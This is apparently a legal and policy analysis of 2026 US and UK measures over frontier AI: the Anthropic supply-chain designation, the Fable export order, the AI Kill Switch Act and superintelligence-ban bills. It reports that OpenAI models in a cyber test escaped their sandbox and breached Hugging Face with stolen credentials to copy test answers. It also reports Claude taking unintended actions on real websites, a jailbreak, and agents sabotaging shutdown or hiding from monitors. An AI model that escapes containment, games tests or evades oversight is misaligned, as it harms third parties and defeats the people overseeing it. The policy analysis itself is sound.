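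The same judges upheld the designation by 2 to 1 on September 25 (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth had not exceeded his authority under the statute or the Constitution, because weighing the risks of a new technology was his responsibility. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on whether Anthropic met the statute's definition of a supply chain risk.

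The two rulings can both stand because they rest on different statutes, and because Lin was also reviewing the sweeping public orders, which are much easier to call punishment than a limit on the Pentagon's own purchases. But the judges disagreed about deference. Lin accepted that officials deserve deference on security matters but still asked what evidence they had, while Katsas left more of that judgment to the secretary.

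The Pentagon can exclude Claude from its systems and from contractors' work for it, but Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's business with other agencies and its business with contractors outside their Pentagon work. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, and the request was pending in mid-November. Congress may settle part of the dispute. According to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War* (2026), a spectator's report of the July hearing in San Francisco, a pending defense bill would bar the government from designating a domestic company for declining contract terms.

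### The June 12 export order

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its two newest and most powerful models, Fable 5, which was open to the public, and Mythos 5. As Anthropic described it, the letter told the company to suspend access for every foreign national, whether abroad or in the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were American, and blocking foreign internet addresses would not have stopped foreign nationals in the United States from using the models. So within hours the company switched off both models for everyone.

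Officials claimed the danger was a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that stop a model from helping with an attack. David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, said a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had shown that Fable could be made to help produce a working cyber weapon. He said the administration used export law only after Anthropic refused its request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the tester had exposed a few minor software vulnerabilities that the government already knew about, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find them.

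Outsiders could not settle the question, because the government published neither the findings nor its reasons. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* quotes a security researcher who reviewed the findings and said that the testers had asked only what "normal defenders would ask AI". Her review gives her opinion some weight, but she is one person. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, which is hard to explain if the danger was as grave as Sacks described.

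#### Was access an export?

The letter relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Commerce Department may privately tell a company that it now needs a license for a particular export, without first publishing a rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that officials had used such letters fairly often to stop sales of chips to China, but never on this scale. Under the same rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country.

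Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds two problems with the letter. First, the letter restricted all foreigners but cited a rule about military intelligence users from a short list of countries, including Russia and China. Second, a person who types a question into Fable never receives the model. Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service that export rules do not cover, and in 2016 it explained that potential access to technology is not the same as receiving it. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January 2026 to extend the rules to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

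The government's best answer is that foreign laboratories can learn a great deal from a model by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own models on the replies. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing this. But this risk would more readily justify limits on mass querying than a ban on every foreign user.

A customer, Legion Legaltech, sued on June 23. Fable was back online one week later, 18 days after the shutdown, according to Rasser (2026) in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. CEPA, a Washington research institute, says the government suddenly lifted the ban. With the order gone, a judge had little reason to decide whether it had been lawful, and Commerce could send a similar letter again.

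#### Rozenshtein's criticism

The fullest early analysis was *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) in *Lawfare*. Rozenshtein had filed a brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon, but he thought the June order had a plausible legal basis, especially for a model's weights, which can be exported. Weights are the numbers that make up a model, and having them would let someone run a copy. He was more doubtful about the legal basis for controlling remote use. He also noted that a control on weights alone would mostly have affected Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom might have been needed to fix the flaw.

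His main complaint was that no standard governed the decision, which he called a "standardless export letter" resting on disputed technical facts. Nobody outside the government could tell how dangerous a jailbreak had to be before officials could withdraw a model, who had to verify it, or what repair would end the ban. He wanted Congress to set standards and a procedure in law. Two days before the order, Amodei had similarly called for mandatory testing by a qualified third party, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. He also thought the government should be able to block a model that such tests found unacceptably dangerous, provided the law guarded against political favoritism.

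Commerce did not need to keep its standard secret, though it can fairly defend the letter by saying that officials had to act within hours and could not publish a working attack. It could have announced what level of danger triggers an order without describing this jailbreak. It could also have offered a prompt hearing after the order, as the Supreme Court generally requires when the government acts first in an emergency.

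### From voluntary testing to "de facto" licensing

Ten days before the letter, Trump had chosen a much milder policy. His Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to create a secret test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to be "covered". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The arrangement is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in that section authorizes mandatory licensing.

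The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that a developer could decline to take part in the plan, and that 30 days might be too short to find the problems. The June letter seemed to make refusal less likely, because it showed companies what might happen if they released a model over the administration's objections. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* concluded that a company now needs the government's permission to release a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable in existence.

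That was an overstatement in June, because Commerce had acted against only one company and soon relented. By October the phrase "de facto licensing" had spread. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions*, published in *Lawfare*, that the administration had drawn up its framework but not published it, so outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether companies could also share them with foreign governments. An unwritten requirement is worse than an official license, which would normally come with criteria, a deadline and a right to appeal. Without written criteria, a company cannot show that it has complied.

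The argument for the voluntary approach is that companies get early warning of dangerous abilities, the government learns about threats sooner, and no agency has to write rules for a technology that changes every few months. The arrangement is a good one if companies really can refuse.

In October the new Super Intelligence Task Force told AI companies to report any rogue behavior by their products and fix it immediately. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) called the directive a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the companies. A State Department spokesman said the cause was an Anthropic test in which a model had submitted visa applications. On October 9 Anthropic had reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including government ones, during tests and internal use. Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal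 evaluations.

This directive had the best factual basis of the three measures, because the behavior had already happened and the company had disclosed it. Reporting is also a milder burden than a shutdown. The weak point is the definition of "rogue". A model that works around a broken web form is far less dangerous than one that hides its actions from its operators, and a company that had to report both in the same way might stop looking hard for either. The directive is also inconsistent with the administration's repeal of Biden's reporting duty. Biden's order named a statute that officials could cite in court. If the October directive has no such basis, companies can legally ignore it, but whether they feel able to depends on what they expect to happen if they do.

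### When a request becomes a threat

The Supreme Court first dealt with this problem in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). Rhode Island had set up a commission to protect young people from indecent books. The commission could not ban anything, but it sent distributors lists of books it found objectionable, thanked them in advance for cooperating, and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. A police officer then visited to ask what they had done. One distributor stopped selling the books, and four publishers sued. The Court ruled for the publishers by 8 to 1, reasoning that people "do not lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats".

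*National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) updated the rule. Maria Vullo, New York's chief insurance regulator, had allegedly told the insurer Lloyd's that she would overlook other violations if it stopped doing business with the NRA. The Supreme Court unanimously held that officials may criticize a group and try to persuade others to shun it, but may not use threats of government action to punish or suppress speech. To distinguish persuasion from coercion, courts usually weigh four factors, none of them decisive: the official's wording and tone, whether the official has power over the listener, whether the listener took the words as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

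Hegseth's ultimatum would meet all four factors. He set a deadline, controlled the contracts and named the penalties, and Anthropic plainly believed him. But the test also requires that the threat be aimed at speech, and before February 26 he mainly wanted a contract term. A government may bargain hard over what it buys. The case against him became much stronger once he ordered military contractors to cut ties with Anthropic after Amodei's public refusal, because he was then using other companies' fear to punish a critic, much as Vullo allegedly had. Lin cited *Vullo* when she rejected the argument that pressure on business relationships cannot violate the First Amendment.

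The request in June that Anthropic withdraw Fable is harder to fit into these cases. Officials had power over the company and soon used it, but Anthropic refused the request, which suggests that it did not yet feel coerced. The formal order that followed can be challenged directly. The larger uncertainty is whether releasing an AI model is speech. If it is not, a company under pressure to withdraw a model could not rely on *Bantam Books* and *Vullo*, and would have to rely on due process and the limits in the statutes.

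The voluntary testing framework would probably survive a challenge today, because its text disclaims any requirement and a court would want evidence of a threat to a particular company. *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londoño, 2026) argues that few clear limits restrain the government's power to penalize AI companies, but the four factors are bad at measuring a general fear of that power. The NSA's reported request to pause cryptography research is closer to the cases, since researchers publish discoveries about ciphers, but the agency may still make such a request as long as it does not threaten.

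Even a strong legal claim reaches court only if someone is willing to sue. Anthropic sued the Pentagon because it stood to lose billions of dollars in revenue. A company that quietly complies keeps its contracts and has nothing to gain from a lawsuit, and its customers may be unable to sue in its place. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users sued over posts that companies had removed after government complaints. They lost because they could not show that officials, rather than the companies, had caused the removals.

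## The AI Kill Switch Act and other shutdown proposals

In June 2026 the Commerce Department had to use export law to force two Anthropic models offline, because no statute gave the government the power to shut down AI. On July 23 Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, to create that power. The bill would let the secretary of homeland security order a company to slow down or shut down an AI model without a judge's permission or a presidential declaration of national emergency.

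### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

Two days before the bill appeared, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and hacked another company. The test measured how well the models could attack computer systems, and OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally stop such attacks. According to OpenAI (2026), the test ran on an isolated network whose only outside link was a program for installing software packages. The models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research prototype, found a previously unknown flaw in that program and worked their way to a machine with internet access.

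They then inferred that Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data, might hold the answers to the test. Using stolen credentials and other previously unknown flaws, they ran code on its servers and copied the answers from its database. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. OpenAI found no evidence that the models were pursuing anything except the answers.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on June 27, weeks before the breach. Staff traced it to AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, which were using an improvised message board to move through the network, but decided the test could continue.

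OpenAI's staff could have ended the test at any time but chose not to, so a law requiring the company to have an off switch would not have prevented the breach. OpenAI now requires responders to pause an agent's activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*.

### Which companies and incidents the Act covers

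The Act applies to AI systems whose development took more than $100 million worth of computing power at market prices. It covers companies that operate such a system, or a product built on one, and offer it to others through an online service, if they earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

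These thresholds measure size and sales, not danger. The Act would not cover a company that keeps its strongest model to itself and sells nothing, or one that only publishes a model's weights for others to download. The secretary, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), would have to update both definitions within 90 days and then every year. Officials could use these updates to close gaps, but also to extend the power to much smaller companies without asking Congress.

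Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off some or all of its users, and shut it down. They would also have to report any "covered incident" within 15 days of learning about it. Four kinds of event count:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
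- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, which the Act calls a "loss-of-control scenario". The examples include changing its own safety restrictions or obtaining its own weights without permission.

Only the second kind requires harm. Leaving harm out of the others is defensible, because a system that resists shutdown is dangerous before it has hurt anyone. But an agent that deletes a log to hide a small mistake might also qualify, so the secretary would have broad discretion over which incidents to act on.

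### Orders, appeals and penalties

The secretary may issue an order only after consulting the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence and determining that a covered incident "has occurred", so a forecast is not enough. A competing bill, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, would let the secretary of commerce act on an "imminent catastrophic risk" before anything has happened. It would also cover a company's internal use of a model and training, which the Kill Switch Act does not mention.

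An order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident". In *AI is already too powerful* (2026), Lieu describes the scheme as one that restricts a model first and shuts it down "only when nothing less will do", but the bill does not require milder steps first. It mentions such steps, including slowing a model down, disabling one capability or moving users to an earlier version, only among the things the secretary must consider when writing rules about companies' technical capabilities. The secretary can order a full shutdown at once if it is proportionate, and a measure can be proportionate even if a milder one would also have worked.

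The company must then preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it has complied. The preservation duty is one of the Act's best features because it keeps the evidence and makes a mistaken shutdown reversible. The secretary must report to Congress on each order, but the Act sets no deadline for the report.

A company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. If the secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company also has 60 days to ask the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, to review the order. Doing both is risky because that court usually will not hear a challenge from someone whose own request for reconsideration is pending. The Act gives customers no right to appeal.

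A company that violates an order can be fined up to $20 million a day, after notice and a hearing. For the smallest covered company, which earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, the maximum fine is about 14 times those daily earnings. For a company earning more than $7.3 billion a year, it is less than a day's sales, so defying the order might look cheaper than obeying it. The attorney general could still ask a judge to enforce the order.

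No clause sets an end date for an order or requires the secretary to review it or to lift it once the company has fixed the problem. The power also has no sunset clause. A company could argue in court that an order was no longer proportionate, but it is uncertain whether that argument would succeed.

### Would the Act have covered the incident that prompted it?

The Act excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", meaning tests that deliberately try to provoke bad behavior. The exclusion has a good purpose, because companies might test less if they had to report every alarming result. But OpenAI's models were taking a structured test when they attacked Hugging Face. The CyberScoop opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* concludes that the bill leaves out the events that prompted it.

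That is probably the most natural reading, though a government lawyer could argue that the test covered only the isolated network, so breaking into another company's servers happened "outside" it. The Act's definition of red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment supports this argument, but the phrase "other structured testing" weakens it because it has no such condition.

The June dispute over Anthropic's Fable model fits no better. The danger was that a person could trick the model into helping with an attack, and a tester found the flaw. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) claims that the bill addresses both incidents, but the bill might not have authorized an order in either. Congress could fix the first problem by ending the exclusion as soon as a test affects someone else's computers.

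### Acting first and holding the hearing later

The Act lets the government shut down a product before the company has had a hearing. The oldest support for this is *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago*, the 1908 decision that let inspectors destroy rotten food and defend the decision afterward. The warehouse had argued there was no emergency, since frozen poultry would keep for another three months. The Supreme Court answered that legislators could decide whether the danger justified acting immediately. A shutdown that preserves the model's weights is easier to defend than destroying the poultry, because the company can get its model back.

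*Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981) is a closer precedent. A federal law required inspectors to stop strip mining immediately when they found an imminent danger to the public. Mine owners objected that they had no hearing beforehand. The Court upheld the law because the danger justified speed, the criteria were specific enough to limit mistakes, and review came promptly. The government had five days to answer a request for temporary relief, a deadline the trial judge had considered too long. If the owner got no hearing near the mine within 30 days, the shutdown order expired.

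The Kill Switch Act has the same five-day period but not the other protections. It requires no hearing, lets the secretary refuse by doing nothing, and has no expiry. Its criteria are also looser, because a model's hidden "intention" is harder for an inspector to see than an unstable slope.

The initial order would very likely survive the *Mathews v. Eldridge* balancing test, since a hearing beforehand would add little if a model were attacking a power grid. A hearing a few days later would burden the government much less and could catch serious errors, because the facts are technical and the company knows its own system best. The Act does not require the secretary to show the company his evidence. After 2001, federal courts faulted the Treasury for freezing assets on a record that the owners could not see, and they might object to a shutdown order on the same ground.

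Review in the D.C. Circuit helps but may be slow. That court refused in April to suspend the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic and did not rule on it until late September. Customers would probably have no due process claim. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the Supreme Court held that nursing home residents had no right to a hearing before the government cut off payments to their home, because their loss was indirect.

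### Would the government have to pay?

Two Supreme Court decisions about wartime mines bear on whether a shutdown would be a taking that requires compensation under the Fifth Amendment. In 1943 the government took possession of coal mines to avert a strike, and in *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951) the Court made it pay for one owner's losses. In October 1942 officials had ordered gold mines to close so that workers and equipment would go to more useful mines. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958), the Court held that the government owed the gold mines' owners nothing, because it had only stopped the mines from being used and had never taken them over.

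A kill switch order resembles the gold mine case because the company keeps its weights and the government does not run the model. When officials restrict how owners use property without taking it, courts usually weigh the owner's loss, the expectations behind the investment, and the character of the government's action. Owners mostly lose, and courts rejected nearly all the claims from businesses that states closed during the pandemic. A company would have a better case if an order against one model stayed in force for years after the danger had passed.

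Even a company that proved the order unlawful would probably get its model back but no money, because takings law compensates owners for lawful takings, not for officials' mistakes. The Act does not provide compensation in such cases either. Requiring compensation for wrongful shutdowns would give officials a reason to check their facts, but a possible billion-dollar bill could also make them hesitate in a real emergency.

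### Are AI models and their outputs speech?

No appeals court has settled whether the First Amendment protects what an AI model writes. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech at an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over the suicide of a 14-year-old boy who had used the chatbot. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media, Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether a company that leaves its content decisions to an AI is still making the kind of human choice that the amendment protects.

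Companies can reasonably reply that they choose the training data and write detailed instructions on how a model should answer, much as an editor shapes a newspaper without writing every line. They can also point out that readers have rights of their own. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court relied on readers' rights to strike down a law that made people ask the post office in writing for communist propaganda mailed from abroad.

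Model weights and training are harder to fit into free speech law than source code, which programmers read to learn ideas. Training involves expressive choices but is also an industrial process that uses large amounts of electricity and machinery.

The Act might survive even if courts decided that outputs are speech. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), New York moved to close an adult bookstore because of prostitution on the premises, and the Court held that the First Amendment did not apply because the law was aimed at the prostitution. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Court assumed that the First Amendment applied to a law that would shut down the video app unless its Chinese owner sold it. It unanimously upheld the law under a less demanding test than strict scrutiny, because Congress was concerned about Chinese access to users' data and not the content of the videos. An order against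 a model that had sabotaged its monitoring would similarly be aimed at the model's conduct.

The milder measures could be more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge than a full shutdown. Suppose a chatbot's medical advice killed ten people, and the secretary ordered the company to stop the model from discussing a particular drug. That order would restrict speech because of its subject, so strict scrutiny would apply if the output counted as speech. Shutting down the whole model would affect far more people's speech, but courts might review it under a less demanding test.

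### The sponsors' case and the objections

Lieu argues that society builds off switches into power grids, subways and jet skis, and that the government already orders dangerous food, toys and cars off the market. He also calls export law a "blunt trade instrument" that left officials no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. His office cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, in which 86 percent of voters supported requiring companies to have a shutdown capability, which is different from supporting a federal power to order shutdowns.

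The recall laws that Lieu cites give companies stronger procedural protections than his bill does. The Food and Drug Administration must first give a company the chance to recall food voluntarily. If it then orders the company to stop selling, it must offer a hearing within two days. Adding the same rule to the Kill Switch Act would have little downside.

*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026), by Kevin Frazier and Lisa Klaassen, argues that it is "dangerously unclear" who would use a kill switch, what it would turn off, and when using it would be justified. Frazier, a Cato Institute writer, also fears that emergency powers over AI will become routine.

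The bill lets the secretary decide whether to order a shutdown, which is not reassuring, because the president can fire him and the two officials he must consult cannot stop him. After the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, it is reasonable to worry that a secretary might use a minor incident as grounds to punish a critic. The bill is less clear about which services a shutdown would disrupt. Many hospitals, banks and software companies may depend on one model, and the duty to consider the effects on critical infrastructure applies to writing the rules, not to issuing an order. Three of the four kinds of incident that can justify an order have no minimum level of harm.

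#### Is the switch itself a target?

The CyberScoop article compares the bill to the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the NSA developed in 1993 with built-in access for the government. A year later, researchers found a serious flaw in that access. The article argues that a mandatory switch would also be a deliberate weakness, and that an attacker who controlled it could turn off AI systems that banks and power grids relied on. Foreign customers might also avoid American models that Washington could turn off.

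The comparison is weaker than it sounds because the government would not hold a key. The company would operate the switch, and companies can already turn off their own models, as Anthropic did within hours in June. But the duty to keep a fast shutdown system ready, and to obey orders "as soon as practicable", would create a new vulnerability, because an attacker could forge an order or bribe the person who carries it out. The Act does not require a secure channel for orders or any drills.

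Other critics doubt that a switch would stop the worst cases. The *Washington Examiner*'s *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday* (2026) describes a rogue AI that has locked out its operators by changing the passwords on its servers. A legal order to those operators would achieve nothing. The company might also not know it needed to act. According to Axios, Anthropic's monitoring missed half of 40 simulated attacks in all ten attempts at each, and reliably caught only eight. These are good reasons to demand working shutdown systems and better monitoring, which the Act's technical requirements could encourage, but they are much weaker reasons for the power to issue orders.

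In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026), Kate Klonick argues that self-serving hype about the Hugging Face breach is steering regulators toward the wrong fixes. The ignored alert in June supports at least part of her argument, since staff judgment contributed to the failure as much as a rogue model did.

### The British amendment on data centers

British legislators had already proposed a shutdown power. In June 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, sponsored *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), with support from Conservative, Plaid Cymru and independent members. The amendment would let ministers write regulations allowing them to shut down a data center, or an AI system running in one, as a last resort.

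The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had contributed to a security or operational failure in an important network, and that the failure posed a "catastrophic risk". This is a stricter test than the American bill applies to loss of control. The minister would also have to report to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate. The regulations would have to require secure channels for orders, regular drills, and a review of what went wrong. A data center could reopen only after that review, but there would be no fixed date for reopening.

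The amendment would let the High Court cancel measures and award compensation, but only when ministers had acted under separate powers for suspected rule-breaking. A company challenging the shutdown order itself would need ordinary judicial review. Closing a whole data center would cut off every other business that used it.

Sobel told the House of Commons that the power would cover the development of superintelligent AI and cases with enough evidence that things "will go wrong" (Parallel Parliament, *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate*, 2026). His text is narrower. It requires an existing failure and covers only AI systems available to many people in Britain or to essential services, so it would not cover a secret model still in development.

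Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a version in the House of Lords. The government rejected the idea in September, arguing that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if it remained available elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which summarized a BBC report. This objection has some force for Britain, since the strongest models come from abroad, but much less for the United States, where several of the leading developers are based.

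On October 19 the British government introduced its own amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026), Elle Smith objects that the amendment would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world.

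### One order, hour by hour

In an invented example, a developer earns $10 billion a year from one model, or about $27 million a day, and a power company uses the model's agents to schedule repairs.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday, 9 a.m. (hour 0) | An agent turns off the program that records its actions. Nobody is hurt, but this is a covered incident because the agent has subverted a monitoring mechanism. |
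| Monday, noon (hour 3) | The power company notices and tells the developer, which cuts off the power company's agents. The developer now has 15 days to report the incident. |
| Tuesday, 9 a.m. (hour 24) | CISA hears about it from the power company. The homeland security secretary consults the other two officials. |
| Tuesday, 11 a.m. (hour 26) | The secretary orders the developer to shut the model down for every customer. The developer has had no hearing and has not seen his evidence. |
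| Tuesday, 1 p.m. (hour 28) | The developer shuts the model down, saves its weights and records, and notifies users. Hospitals that use it to sort test results go back to doing so by hand. |
| Wednesday, 11 a.m. (hour 50) | The developer asks the secretary to reconsider, pointing out that it cut off the agents on Monday. The order stays in force. |
| Thursday, 11 a.m. (hour 74) | The 48-hour period for asking him to reconsider ends. |
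| The next Monday, 11 a.m. (hour 170) | The secretary has not answered, so the request fails. The developer asks the D.C. Circuit to review the order and suspend it in the meantime. |

By then the developer would have lost about $160 million in sales if all its revenue from the model had stopped. Defying the order would have risked about $120 million in fines. The developer could also have gone to court on Tuesday afternoon instead of waiting for the secretary, which would probably have been wiser.

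Ordering the developer to keep the agents away from power companies until it fixed the fault would have dealt with the danger at a small fraction of the cost. A judge might well decide that the full shutdown was disproportionate, but the Act sets no deadline for a ruling. Under the food recall law, the developer would have had a hearing by Thursday morning, and under the strip mining law, the order would have expired after 30 days without a hearing. Under the Kill Switch Act, the order lasts until the secretary lifts it or a court sets it aside.

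## Proposals to declare AI a national emergency and ban superintelligence

On December 2, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders told the Senate that AI "is a national emergency and demands immediate and bold action from Congress". Sanders, a Vermont independent who sides with the Democrats, wants to ban superintelligence, usually defined as AI that exceeds the best humans at essentially all mental work. His prepared remarks cited the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio on the risk of human extinction, and company leaders such as Anthropic's Dario Amodei on the risk of losing control of AI (Curi, 2026, *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency*). He admitted that these fears might be misplaced but said he would "rather be safe than sorry" (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*).

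Sanders's speech changed no law, because only the president can declare an emergency under the National Emergencies Act. Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, adds that no vote followed and that Sanders's bill had not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September. Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January, when Democrats take control of both houses, though President Trump could still veto it.

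Sanders used the word "emergency" to press for an ordinary law, not to ask anyone to use emergency powers. That law raises different legal problems from a presidential declaration.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders announced the bill on September 3 with Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat in the House. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would ban developing or deploying superintelligence. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency was running and had written safety rules. The agency would monitor the most capable models and supervise both the removal of abilities such as subverting a shutdown command and the destruction of any superintelligence.

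People who tried to violate or get around the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means dissolving a company or barring it from business. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking a worldwide ban through treaties and export controls.

The ban's scope depends on the definition of superintelligence. When Sanders announced the bill, he described superintelligence as a mind "smarter than any human". The bill's summary sets a much lower threshold, covering any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It separately covers systems able to plan and carry out actions to disempower humanity. OpenAI released its Astra model on the day of the announcement, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might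 qualify as artificial general intelligence. A prosecutor could therefore argue that the ban covered products already on sale.

Daniel Castro, president of the technology think tank ITIF (2026), objected that banning advances in AI would delay medical breakthroughs and keep prices higher for families. His description overstates the effect of banning only superintelligence, but it fits the bill's definition fairly well.

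### What a presidential declaration could unlock

If a president agreed with Sanders and wanted to stop an American company from training a more powerful model at a data center in Texas, declaring an emergency would not be enough. The president would also need a standby statute that allowed the order.

The most obvious legal basis for emergency action is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which requires a threat that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. A president could point to Chinese laboratories that copy American models, or to foreign hackers who might steal a model's weights. These threats would support limits on foreign access. They would hardly support halting a training run in Texas over fears that the company might lose control of its own model, since that danger would be domestic.

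IEEPA's other condition, a foreign interest in the transaction, would be easier to meet. Courts have interpreted "interest" broadly, and the largest AI companies have foreign investors and customers, so the government could argue that many of their dealings qualify. But the Supreme Court ruled in February that the act's general wording does not authorize tariffs, and it would probably be just as reluctant to let the government use that wording to halt an American industry.

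The exemption for informational materials would also be an obstacle. In 2020 Trump used IEEPA to try to ban TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. Two federal judges blocked the restrictions that fall, largely because the videos people shared were informational materials. A chatbot's written answers to a customer abroad look much like informational materials too. It is less clear that the exemption would cover a model's weights, because it does not protect exports that the government already controls on certain national security grounds.

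IEEPA works better against foreign AI companies. In August 2023 Joe Biden declared a national emergency over China's development of sensitive military technologies, including AI, and the Treasury used it to restrict American investment in Chinese AI firms. The restriction fit the statute because the threat, the companies and the transactions were all foreign.

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets a president who has proclaimed a national emergency close radio stations or have the government take them over, paying the owners for the use. Congress extended the section to wires and cables a few weeks after Pearl Harbor, but for these the president must proclaim a war or the threat of one. The power over wires and cables ends at most six months after the war or threat does. The section also lets Congress end it sooner by a vote of both houses without the president's signature, but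 the Supreme Court made such votes ineffective in *Chadha*.

Data centers are connected mainly by fiber-optic cable, so the stricter condition would probably apply to the one in Texas. If there were a threat of war, the president might be able to cut its connections. The company could still train its model inside the building, unless a court accepted that a data center is a "facility" for wire communication. The power would be more useful if a rogue model were copying itself across networks, but closing those networks would also cut off hospitals and banks.

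A president who declared an AI emergency would therefore gain substantial power over foreign trade and some communications but little clear authority to pause AI development at home. The Defense Production Act needs no declaration, but Congress designed it to make companies produce things. Officials have not always made clear which law they mean to use. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026), senators asked the administration in August what legal authority it would claim for restricting AI models and whether it would again use export law against foreigners inside the United States.

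### The SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act

Congress could instead pass a law creating the power it wants. Two bills that would do so appeared in the same week as the speech, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them.

The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organizations would do the checking. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by the Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. The commerce secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Commerce Department's AI testing center could also limit how fast a company's models improved and require a certain level of human oversight, so it could in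 effect ban fully automated AI research. Officials could use these powers to slow progress toward superintelligence without having to define it.

The SAFE AI Act also has an emergency provision, which would let the commerce secretary order a halt almost as soon as the bill became law. Most of the other measures would wait 18 months, which Hashim and his colleagues say is too slow for a technology that changes so quickly. During that time, the secretary could halt a model before the standards and evaluators existed to show whether it was dangerous. Congress would be giving statutory backing to something like the June export letter to Anthropic, which Alan Rozenshtein criticized because no standard governed it. A short list of interim criteria would help, as would a rule that a halt lapses after a few weeks unless a judge sees evidence for it.

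The MONITOR Act depends on routine approval, which Hashim and colleagues say would formalize what the administration already does. If courts decide that releasing a model is speech, the approval process would need strict safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state film censorship board, the Supreme Court held that a censor must decide quickly and go to court to justify a ban, and that the court must rule promptly. Congress could put the same rules in the MONITOR Act now with little downside.

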